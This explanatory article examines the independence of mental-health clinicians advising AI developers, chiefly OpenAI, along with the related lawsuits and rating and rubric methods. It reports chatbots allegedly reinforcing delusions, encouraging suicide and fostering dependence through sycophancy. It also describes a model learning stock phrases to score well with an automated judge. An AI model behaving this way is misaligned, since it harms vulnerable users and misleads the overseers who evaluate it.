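# Clinicians inside AI companies: mental-health expertise and the problem of independence

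## Why AI developers recruit mental-health clinicians

AI developers, the companies that train and offer AI models, now employ psychiatrists and psychologists, pay clinicians to judge their chatbots' answers and appoint councils of outside experts on wellbeing. Clinical input means any judgement by a mental-health professional that a developer uses to design, train, test or govern a product. Developers want it because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them in acute distress, and because bereaved families have sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. But the developer also pays for this advice, picks the people who give it and decides whether to follow it. The problem of independence is whether such advice can be trusted and how anyone outside the company could tell.

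### How a chatbot comes to answer as it does

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a program that converses in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a very large set of numbers. The developer adjusts these numbers using an enormous amount of text until the program is good at predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The program writes a reply one word at a time, adding each predicted word to the text before predicting the next.

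That first training makes a model fluent but does very little else. The model may continue a despairing message in any way its source text might have, kind or cruel. Developers therefore train it further towards the kind of answers people prefer. People write good answers for it to imitate, or compare two answers and mark the better one. If the people or programs that grade the answers tend to give agreement higher marks, the model will drift towards agreeing with whatever a user believes, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Developers also write policies on how the model should handle particular situations, including messages about suicide, and use them to guide the training and to instruct the finished product.

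A generative model has no line of code that an engineer can correct to fix a bad answer. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, as saying that people program each behaviour into ordinary software, but nobody can say precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. Developers can instead change the examples, the marks and the policies, and then test again. At each step, somebody has to know which of two replies to a frightened person is better.

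### Who confides in a chatbot, and why

More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Most of them want help with something mundane, but in autumn 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in any given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR multiplied the two figures in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) and got more than 1.35 million people a week. That number is rough, because the percentage is older than the user count and a measure of explicit signs will miss people who only hint. If 1% of those people received a harmful reply, about 13,500 people would be affected every week.

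NPR cites two surveys that measure slightly different things. In one, by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, three in ten adults used digital tools, including apps and chatbots, for their mental health. The other, a 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, put the share among teenagers and young adults at up to one in five. Developers do not market general chatbots as health care, and regulators do not treat them as such.

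Part of a chatbot's appeal is practical, since it is free and available at any hour. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that many people avoid sharing their struggles with each other for fear of being a burden, and that a machine does not seem to judge them. The main example in NPR's report is Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health-policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, a friend found on her laptop nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. Neither her parents nor her human therapist had known how ill she was. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she called it. Her parents chose not to sue. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people, though the transcripts cannot show whether it did.

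### The harms at issue

Three harms recur in the complaints and in clinicians' warnings.

- **Poor responses to suicidal thoughts.** A chatbot may miss the signs of a crisis, answer in a way that encourages the person, or offer a phone number and then carry on as before. Most developers have tightened their safeguards in the past year, and by NPR's account their chatbots no longer encourage suicide.
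- **Reinforcement of delusions or mania.** A sycophantic model may agree with a false belief and elaborate on it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports one such allegation, from a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.
- **Emotional dependence.** A user may come to rely on the chatbot in place of other people. In the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lawyers for the plaintiffs blamed design choices for this, among them a memory that stores intimate details, human-like displays of empathy and constant availability.

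It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused any of these harms. People often turn to chatbots because they are already unwell, so illness and heavy use will appear together even where the chatbot caused no harm. A court has to judge what would have happened to one person without the chatbot, using one set of transcripts.

### Lawsuits and inquiries, 2025 to 2026

In October 2024, Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, faced what the plaintiffs' lawyers described as the first wrongful-death suit in the United States over a chatbot. On 26 August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist" and that the company had never stopped the dangerous conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the family argued OpenAI clearly could have stopped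 them, because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

In its court reply that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that Raine had told the chatbot about having had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

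On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, announced that it was sending letters to Alphabet, Meta, Snap, Character Technologies, OpenAI and xAI. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency wanted to know what, if anything, the companies had done to evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions and to limit harm to children and teenagers. The agency did not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

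In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released its model GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025).

On 3 February 2026 a judge in San Francisco granted the plaintiffs' petition to coordinate the California cases, by then twelve, under one court. OpenAI had supported the petition, but Raine's father opposed it. A federal case over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths remained separate, and the judge there declined in April to pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman, who now presides over the coordinated cases, approved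 a leadership team for the plaintiffs. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) describes their claims as being against both OpenAI and Microsoft.

State governments then began to sue as well. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its harmful products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

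The California proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would put it outside product-liability law. The families say its makers chose emotional intimacy over safety, and that this choice is a product defect. A federal court in Florida has already let product claims against Character.AI go forward because they concerned specific design features. That ruling does not bind the California court, and it did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death in question.

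### Two reasons to call a clinician

In its answer to the Raine family, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had pointed their suicidal son towards help more than 100 times. Even if that figure is right, it does not show whether the safeguard worked. A developer's engineers can count the referrals, but they lack the experience with suicidal patients needed to judge whether another would help someone who has kept talking without acting on the earlier ones. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a connection to a human trained in assessing suicide risk, and that chatbots do not provide one.

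The other harms raise similar questions. Flatly contradicting a person's delusion may drive them away, and agreeing may reinforce it, so clinicians learn to respond to the fear without endorsing the belief. Comfort can help someone through a bad week, but it can also become a way of avoiding everyone else. Software engineers have no particular training in telling helpful responses from harmful ones, so a developer that wants its model to do this has to learn how from people with that expertise.

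The second reason is the company's image, in court and outside it. In its February 2026 post, OpenAI credited its expert council and a network of physicians with helping on a planned safety feature, then discussed the lawsuits against it under the next heading. When the eight states sued in October, the company said it would "continue to work with experts", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Both statements show that consulting experts is useful in public argument whether or not it improves the product, though neither shows that the consultation was insincere.

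Consulting clinicians may also help a company in court. Several of the claims rest on negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care, and having asked qualified people is some evidence that it did. Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product however careful it was, so the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product or a service affects how much a record of consultation helps the defence. The record can also hurt the defence, because a clinician's written warning that the company set aside could become evidence for the other side. The November 2025 plaintiffs built part of their case on alleged internal warnings, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the state attorneys general point to whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs as a sign that OpenAI should have known of the dangers. A cautious legal department might therefore be happy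 to announce a council but reluctant to have it put specific objections in writing.

A company's needs for knowledge and protection often agree, since a better reply to a suicidal user helps both the user and the company's legal defence. They conflict when a clinician's advice is expensive to follow. A clinician might recommend making the chatbot less warm, ending long conversations, or delaying a release. A company that mainly wants knowledge has reason to seek out the clinician most likely to find fault, while one that mainly wants protection needs only a respected clinician with mild opinions.

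### Independence, credibility and influence

People who argue about these arrangements often run together three properties of advice.

Advisers are independent to the extent that the company does not control their selection, pay, access to information, conclusions or freedom to publish. A professor who takes no fee, for example, is financially independent of the developer but still depends on it for information if they can study only the conversations it hands over.

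Credibility is how far other people, such as users, judges and fellow clinicians, believe the advice. Much of it comes from the adviser's qualifications, reputation and apparent independence, though an adviser can appear independent without being so.

Advice has influence if the company's product, policy or release date would have been different without it.

Advice can be independent and have no influence. A university psychiatrist with no ties to any developer might publish a careful study showing that a chatbot handles suicidal users worse as conversations grow longer, and the developer might read it and change nothing. A psychologist on the developer's payroll could have influence without being independent. If the psychologist rewrites the policy on delusions and the next model follows the new version, they may have altered more conversations than any outside critic, but the company sets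 their salary, controls the data and can end their contract.

The employed psychologist's advice may also be entirely right, but without independence, outsiders have one less reason to believe it and need some other way to check it. A council of well-known professors can lend a developer credibility on the day it is announced, before any of them has given advice.

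## Employees, contractors, council members and partners

A developer can bring in a clinician in five main ways. It can hire one as a salaried employee, or pay one by the task to write and rate a chatbot's answers. Both are embedded clinicians, meaning that they work for the company and it sets their tasks. A developer can also appoint a clinician to an advisory council, a standing group of outside experts who advise it but have no power to make decisions. It can work with an organisation that has its own clinicians, such as a professional association. Or it can give a researcher a grant to do the work at a university.

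Clinicians in these roles differ in their access to the company and in what they would lose by falling out with it. Employees can often read internal documents and speak up in the meetings where the company settles its policies. A professor on a council seldom can, but would still have a university salary after a dispute. Staff of a partner organisation answer to their own employer, which may want to stay on good terms with the developer. A grant holder may be free to publish any findings.

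OpenAI has used some version of all five.

### OpenAI's employees and its physician network

In 2025 OpenAI told the news site Futurism that it had hired a full-time psychiatrist to help research how its products affect users' mental health. The psychiatrist had a background in forensic psychiatry, which deals with legal questions. Landymore noted in *OpenAI Says It's Hired a Forensic Psychiatrist* that it was unclear how large a role the psychiatrist would have or whether OpenAI would heed the advice.

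OpenAI did not name the psychiatrist it told Futurism about. It employs a researcher with a forensic psychiatry background, Declan Grabb, whom it introduced as the host of an online panel in *AI in Clinical Mental Health*, but it did not say there that Grabb was that psychiatrist. Grabb works on the Safety Systems team and, before joining the staff, tested advanced models for OpenAI as a member of the OpenAI Forum, the company's community of outside participants.

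A much larger number of clinicians belong to what OpenAI calls its Global Physician Network. On 2 September 2025 the company counted more than 90 physicians from 30 countries who had helped with ChatGPT's handling of mental health, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI’s mental health roadmap*. Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries, more than 170 of whom had recently supported the company's mental-health research. By August 2026 the company was working with "more than 260 mental health experts", according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), which did not say whether all of them belong to the network.

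An outsider can learn very little from these totals about how much work anyone did. Each of the 170 clinicians did at least one of four things: wrote ideal answers to mental-health prompts, analysed the model's answers, rated their safety, or gave general guidance. Someone who spent an afternoon rating answers would count the same as someone who spent months on the company's policy on delusions. The network also helps write tests that OpenAI runs on new models before release, so a few of its members could have a good deal of influence, but OpenAI has not said which ones.

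OpenAI also called the mental-health clinicians who graded its updated model "independent", which may well be right if it meant only that they were not on its staff. But the company assembled the network of clinicians, chose the difficult conversations for the test and published the results. A clinician in that position can rate each answer honestly and still have no say in which answers they see or what OpenAI tells the public about the scores.

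### The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI said that it was creating a council of experts in mental health and youth development on 2 September 2025, a week after the Raine family sued. It announced the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October, with eight members, whom Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* listed at the time:

- David Bickham, who studies young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital
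- Mathilde Cerioli, a cognitive neuroscientist at everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with children and AI
- Munmun De Choudhury, a professor of interactive computing at Georgia Tech who works on mental health online
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College and co-founder of Arcade Therapeutics, which works on digital mental health
- Sara Johansen, a psychiatrist who founded Stanford University's Digital Mental Health Clinic
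- David Mohr, who directs a centre for behavioural intervention technologies at Northwestern University
- Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford professor who studies how social media and video games affect wellbeing
- Robert Ross, a former paediatrician who ran The California Endowment, a health foundation

Most of them study how technology affects people. Johansen was the only psychiatrist.

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's job as advising the company, asking questions and helping define what healthy interactions with AI look like at any age. The council meets regularly with OpenAI's teams on subjects such as how a model should behave in sensitive situations. OpenAI had already consulted some of the members informally while developing parental controls. It says they helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager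 may be in distress, and that their comments made the wording of those messages more caring and respectful. This influence is real but limited, and the announcement gives no example of members stopping something OpenAI wanted to do.

In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". This statement helps the public by making it harder for the company to blame its advisers if a safeguard fails. It also confirms that the council cannot hold back a product.

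The loudest early complaint about OpenAI's wellness council was that it had no suicide-prevention specialist. Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, pointed out the omission and noted that a teenager's suicide had set off the scrutiny the company was facing. In September, before the council was announced, dozens of suicide-prevention experts had urged OpenAI to consult people who knew the research on what works. De Choudhury was the member whose work came closest to the field. Her 2023 study, funded in part by the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, noted that the therapy chatbots then available detected suicidal behaviour only about half the time.

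OpenAI could answer that it had this expertise elsewhere, since it says the clinicians in its physician network cover crisis intervention as well as psychiatry, psychology and paediatrics. That answers part of the complaint, because a specialist in the network might well improve the model's replies. But it is the council that meets the product teams regularly to discuss the company's general approach. Its members' names and reputations are also public, so journalists could identify and contact a suicide-prevention specialist on the council who disagreed with OpenAI.

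The members of OpenAI's council joined with different opinions of AI. According to Belanger, Dennis-Tiwary wrote in 2024 that the use of social AI among children and other vulnerable people was "of immense ethical concern", and Mohr said that year that AI was not close to being able to act as a therapist. Cerioli had warned that children whose first social contacts are with endlessly accommodating machines may become unable to handle contradiction. Others were more hopeful. De Choudhury had said that a bond with a machine can be better than no connection at all, and Johansen saw great potential for AI in mental-health support. Przybylski had co-authored a 2023 study that disputed the idea that internet access has harmed mental health in general.

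One of them, Ross, had already been an adviser to OpenAI's commission on its nonprofit work. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* describes the commission as a source of strategic guidance on philanthropy.

### Partners and grants

The American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, is OpenAI's most prominent partner in this area. They have held a joint meeting on young people's mental health and plan to write guidance for parents and clinicians. The association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, said the purpose was to get psychological knowledge to the people who build these systems. Such a partner has its own staff and governing rules, so OpenAI cannot dismiss its psychologists, but it can end the partnership or stop seeking its advice.

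Grants go to people who may have no other connection with the company. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for what the company called independent research on safety and wellbeing. Grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, according to Opportunity Desk (2025). Applicants had less than three weeks, and more than 1,000 applied. If every grant had been for the maximum, the money would have covered 20 projects, or at most one application in 50.

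OpenAI (2025) told applicants that the programme came from its safety systems organisation and that a panel of internal researchers and experts would choose the winners. The money came from the company itself, OpenAI Group PBC, not the OpenAI Foundation, according to the terms that the funding directory Granted AI reproduced. So the company decided which questions to fund, even though the researchers might find fault with its product. Outsiders would need to see the rejected proposals to know whether it turned down awkward ones.

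An opinion piece on UC Riverside's website (2025) called the programme "grantwashing". It argued that technology companies under scrutiny give small sums to research that cannot succeed because the companies withhold the information and resources it needs. OpenAI had announced the grants a week after its lawyers denied responsibility for a teenager's death. The timing is suggestive at most, and the point about data seems much stronger. A researcher can use $100,000 to interview users or send test messages to the public version of ChatGPT. But even a larger grant would not let them study how real conversations changed after an update if OpenAI keeps the records to itself.

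A researcher can take OpenAI's money and still study harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 real-world reports. Two of its authors declare mental-health research funding from OpenAI, but say that it was unrelated to the study and that the company had no role in the work. This is one example, and it would be more useful to hear from any researchers who dropped a critical project after getting a grant, or never proposed one.

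### The terms of each tie

OpenAI has been fairly open about who its experts are and what they work on, but it has published much less about their contracts. In the table, "not stated" marks a term that OpenAI left out when it announced the role.

| Tie | Who chooses | Who pays | Who supervises | What the clinician can see | Confidentiality | How the tie ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee (the psychiatrist hired in 2025) | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
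| Contractor or rater (Global Physician Network) | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | The prompts and answers they work on; otherwise not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Council member (Expert Council) | OpenAI | Not stated | Nobody named; members meet OpenAI's teams | Sessions on current work; otherwise not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Partner's staff (American Psychological Association) | Not stated | Not stated | Their own organisation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
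| Grant recipient | A panel of OpenAI's researchers and experts | OpenAI Group PBC | Their own institution, if they have one | Depends on the grant | Depends on the grant | When the funded project does, unless the terms differ |

A manager assigns an employee's work, and in most of the United States either side can end the job at any time unless a contract or law prevents it.

For the council, though, the missing terms determine how independent the members are. Belanger writes that OpenAI "hired" them. OpenAI says it "assembled" them and does not mention a fee in its announcement. A member who takes no money and can speak freely would be more independent than one who receives a large fee and has signed a broad confidentiality agreement, yet both would appear on the same web page under the same title.

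Companies normally require confidentiality before showing outsiders an unreleased product, but the scope of the agreement determines what a council member can say after resigning. If it covers only product plans, the member can still tell the public that OpenAI rejected the council's advice on suicidal users. If it covers everything said in the meetings, the member cannot explain the resignation, and the public learns only that the member has left.

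### Other developers

The evidence about other companies comes mostly from academics, who have to declare their ties when they publish.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a study of how chatbots behave in mental-health conversations, discloses ties to Microsoft AI, the Microsoft division that makes the Copilot assistant. One author is a principal applied scientist there and owns Microsoft stock as part of normal pay. Another is a paid consultant to the division. Microsoft AI paid for the hand-labelling of the study's material, which the employee carried out. An award to the employee from the UK government's AI Security Institute paid for the simulated conversations. The employee also has funding from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity.

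The same person can work for a developer, own its stock and hold a public grant during a single study. The stock is probably the least important of these ties, since one paper on chatbots will hardly move the share price of a company as large as Microsoft. A salary from the division that makes the product is a closer tie.

Shares can matter far more at a small company. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial involving Flourish Science, which makes an AI wellbeing app. Cachia and Zhao are employees of the company and sit on its board. A third author, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, advises the company and holds shares in it. The other three authors, who declare no conflict of interest, recruited the participants and collected the data.

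That division of labour is a sensible precaution, because the people with a financial stake did not run the sites, where they could have influenced who took part or what was recorded. It offers less protection when someone chooses which results to emphasise. As directors of Flourish, Cachia and Zhao can vote on what the company does, which no member of OpenAI's council can do in that role. They have far more power than council members to act on the science, but they also have far more to lose if the findings are disappointing.

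At least one adviser to OpenAI also serves on Google's advisory group on young people and technology. In January 2026, a statement by Przybylski in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age* listed both OpenAI's council and the Google Expert Advisory on Youth & Tech. It said that his current funding came from British research councils and that he gives any profits to charity, but not whether either company pays him. Advising two competitors may make it easier for an academic to fall out with one of them, but it also gives him reason to stay on good terms with two companies in the same industry.

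This picture is patchy because only some of these clinicians publish. Professors do, and journals and universities ask them to declare their interests. A therapist who rates answers for a developer and never publishes leaves no public trace unless the company mentions it.

### People who change roles

Sara Johansen advised OpenAI before becoming an employee. At Stanford, she treated patients, advised start-ups and worked as an industry consultant on the design of mental-health products, according to Stanford HAI's profile *Sara Johansen*. She joined OpenAI's council as an outside expert in October 2025. By August 2026 she was the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy, and she spoke for it when it announced its work with the American Psychological Association.

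There is a good case for a move like this. A psychiatrist who works every day on product policy, the rules for what a product may do, can probably change more than one who attends occasional meetings. Her appointment also put a clinician in a job that might have gone to someone with no experience of patients. But the council lost its only psychiatrist, and OpenAI now pays a salary to someone whose role had been to advise it from outside. Other members may also notice that a council seat can lead to a senior job, though a single case can't show whether that makes anyone less critical in meetings.

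The council's published membership has also shrunk. In June 2026, OpenAI's web page was still dated 14 October 2025 but listed only six members. Johansen and Przybylski were missing. The page did not mention the change, so a new reader would have assumed that the council started with six. Johansen's job would explain her absence if she had started it by then, but OpenAI's August announcement does not give a start date. Przybylski's Oxford profile still listed him as a member in January, and it is not publicly known why his name disappeared. None of the six was a psychiatrist, although OpenAI still said on the page that it had broadened its search to include experts in psychiatry.

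Employees also move between competitors. Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to signs of emotional over-reliance or mental distress, a question she described as having "almost no established precedents". She spent three years at the company and built up its model policy team. She then joined Anthropic's alignment team, which works on making models behave as their developers intend, as The Verge reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*. People with this experience are rare, which gives them some protection if they argue with a manager, because a competitor would gladly hire them. Contractors who rate answers by the task probably don't have that protection.

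A departure can change a great deal for the clinicians who stay, even if their contracts stay the same. WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* reports that after Vallone announced she was leaving, OpenAI said her team would report to Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, until it found a replacement. Heidecke has since left too. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reports that Chloé Bakalar, who was previously Meta's chief ethicist, has also left. Outside advisers have no vote on who replaces them. If a manager who acted on a psychologist's suggestions leaves, the psychologist may have to start again with someone who has never asked for any.

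## How a clinician's judgement reaches the model

Before a psychiatrist's objection to a dangerous chatbot answer can change the model, somebody has to turn it into a form that training software can use, such as an example to imitate or a score. The process has about eight steps. People define the risk, write the answer they wanted, turn it into a rubric (a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring answers) and rate sample answers. The developer then trains the model, tests it, decides what score is good enough and releases it.

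### Defining the risk

OpenAI described its version of this process in October 2025, when it explained how it had changed ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. The company first maps out the possible harms and begins to measure them. It reviews its definitions and policies with outside experts after it has decided what to look for, then changes the model and the product and measures again.

OpenAI started with psychosis and mania, for example, because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and because its earlier work on suicide already covered depression at its most acute. It says the clinicians it consulted "validated" this choice. They may well have agreed completely, but confirming a plan is a smaller role than making one, and a clinician who thought eating disorders were more urgent would have had to persuade the company to change its first choice.

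For each risk, OpenAI writes a guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing what the relevant conversations look like and what the model should and should not do in them. The one on emotional reliance has to separate healthy use from worrying use, such as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A widower who talks to ChatGPT for two hours every evening could belong in either group. A clinician can explain what else matters, such as whether he has stopped seeing his friends. The company decides how much of that its software will try to detect and how many false alarms to accept.

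False alarms are a serious problem because these conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose 70 people in a group of 100,000 show these signs, and a detector catches 63 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 1,000 people by mistake, so roughly 94% of its alarms will be false. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people who show signs. Clinicians can judge how much harm each kind of mistake does, but the company chooses how strict the detector is.

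### Writing the answer

Some of OpenAI's clinicians wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, and the company published a few sample answers. In one, a frightened user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, tells the user plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, and suggests calming exercises, such as naming five things they can see. It then recommends talking to a professional, a friend or a crisis line, and asks what feels most frightening. This single reply involves many clinical choices. A clinician might prefer to approach the belief more gradually, or to ask about the person's safety before offering any exercises.

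In another sample, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people. The model replies that it is there to add to the good things people give, not replace them, and ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. One clinician could defend that question as a way to find out what is going wrong in the person's other relationships, while another could object that it keeps a lonely person talking to a machine. Both views are reasonable, and OpenAI decides which one the model learns from.

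### Turning the answer into points

An ideal answer fits only one conversation, but developers need to grade many thousands. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test made of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric, with 48,562 criteria in all. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Some conversations came from software and others from people trying to make the models fail, and OpenAI picked them partly for their difficulty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. TechRound reports that a criterion can add up to 10 points to an answer's score, or subtract points if the answer misleads the user.

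The score for an answer is the sum of its points, including penalties, divided by the total of all the positive points available. The weights can matter as much as the criteria do. Imagine a rubric for a user who has barely slept in days and feels chosen for a special mission:

- 8 points for urging the user to see a doctor today
- 5 points for asking about sleep and safety
- 2 points for kind, plain wording
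- minus 9 points for agreeing that the mission is real

One answer earns all 15 positive points but endorses the mission, which carries a 9-point penalty, so it scores (15 − 9) / 15, or 0.40. A second answer neither mentions a doctor nor endorses the mission. It earns 7 of the 15 points and scores about 0.47. Reducing the penalty to 6 points would raise the first answer's score to 0.60, above the second's, even though no clinician had changed their mind about either answer.

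In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, a team led from the MIT Media Lab, compared ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations and found that the rankings changed with the weighting. The models differed by 38.6 percentage points in how often they avoided harmful behaviour, but by only 15.9 points in how often they did something helpful. A test that mostly rewards helpfulness would therefore hide much of the difference between a safe model and an unsafe one.

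Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench. This gives them substantial influence, probably the most lasting kind a clinician can have over models, because developers will apply the same criteria to later models.

### Rating the model's answers

For its October 2025 report, OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new version of GPT-5 with older models by reviewing more than 1,800 answers about serious mental-health situations. It also ran automated tests with more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas, and estimated how often the model fell short in real use.

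| Area | Clinicians: fall in undesired answers, against GPT-4o | Automated test: answers that met OpenAI's standard, earlier GPT-5 to new GPT-5 | Real use: estimated fall in answers below the standard, against GPT-5 of 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (677 answers) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 answers) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
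| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 answers) | 50% to 97% | About 80% |

All the measures improved in all three areas, which is decent evidence that the model got better, but it is harder to say by how much. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with an earlier GPT-5, so nobody can use the table to check the software's grades against the clinicians'. A 39% fall could also mean a drop from 50 bad answers in 100 to about 30, or from 10 to about 6. And OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. That was sensible, since easy ones would have produced near-perfect scores, but it means that the failure rates do not describe ordinary use of ChatGPT.

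The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of the answers, depending on the area, so the verdict on roughly one answer in four depended on which clinician read it.

Raw agreement flatters the raters a little, because two people will sometimes agree by luck. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Here is an illustration. Two clinicians agree on 75% of answers, and each accepts 60% of them. If they had judged at random at those rates, both would have accepted an answer 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both would have rejected it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.52. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

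(0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.48

These clinicians achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. If each had accepted 80% of the answers instead, chance agreement would have been 0.68, and the same 75% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.22. OpenAI described its clinicians' agreement as fair and gave the percentages, but readers can't calculate kappa without also knowing how often the clinicians accepted an answer.

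Some of this disagreement probably comes from careless reading, which training can reduce. The clinicians who rated transcripts for *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle high-risk mental-health conversations, were first trained and calibrated on its rubric. But clinicians can also have good reasons to disagree, for example about how soon to bring up a crisis line with someone who has only hinted at suicide. Training raters to apply a rubric the same way can hide such disagreements, and whoever runs the training has a lot of influence over which view prevails. One researcher led the development of the *K-Bench* rubric and also supervised the clinical validation. An outside panel, which included people with their own experience of mental-health problems, also contributed.

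### Combining the verdicts

When clinicians disagree, somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. A second illustration shows how much depends on that decision. Three clinicians read the same answers, and each of them objects to any given answer with a probability of 0.2, independently of the other two. Under a rule that one objection is enough, an answer passes only if all three accept it, which happens with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. The rule flags the other 48.8% of answers. Under a majority rule, at least two clinicians have to object:

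3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Under this rule, only 10.4% of answers fail. The company could use the same ratings to report that either 51% or 90% of its answers were safe, so whoever picks the rule determines the reported safety rate.

Real clinicians' verdicts are not independent. Clinicians tend to object to the same terrible answers, which brings the two results closer together. If they always agreed, both rules would flag 20%. Each rule can be defended, because a single objection may come from the only clinician who has treated many suicidal teenagers, or from one who dislikes every answer a machine gives. In its October 2025 post, OpenAI did not explain how it combined the verdicts when more than one clinician rated an answer.

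For *HealthBench-Psych*, a team at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked three clinicians to decide which HealthBench conversations were about mental health. In the second round, one reviewer was much more lenient than the others. Agreement among all three, corrected for chance by a different method, was 0.49, but it was 0.84 for the other two alone. The team had already chosen a majority rule, so the lenient reviewer could not include a conversation without another reviewer's vote.

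### Training and automated judges

Training a model takes far more than 1,800 answers, which is already a lot for clinicians to read. Developers therefore also use an automated judge, a language model that takes a conversation, an answer and a criterion, and outputs whether the answer meets the criterion. They can use these verdicts to test a model or as scores in training.

Clinicians may supply the rubric and the sample ratings at this stage, but the company chooses the judge and writes its instructions. The company also decides how much a good mental-health score counts in training compared with its other goals, such as answers that users enjoy. A clinician's criterion in the rubric can have almost no effect if the company gives it too little weight.

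Using the same judge for training and testing creates another danger. If the judge can't distinguish a sympathetic answer from one full of stock phrases, the model will learn the phrases and score very well on the test. Clinicians who read fresh answers from the finished model could notice the problem, so OpenAI had good reason to have them do this in 2025 as well as running automated tests.

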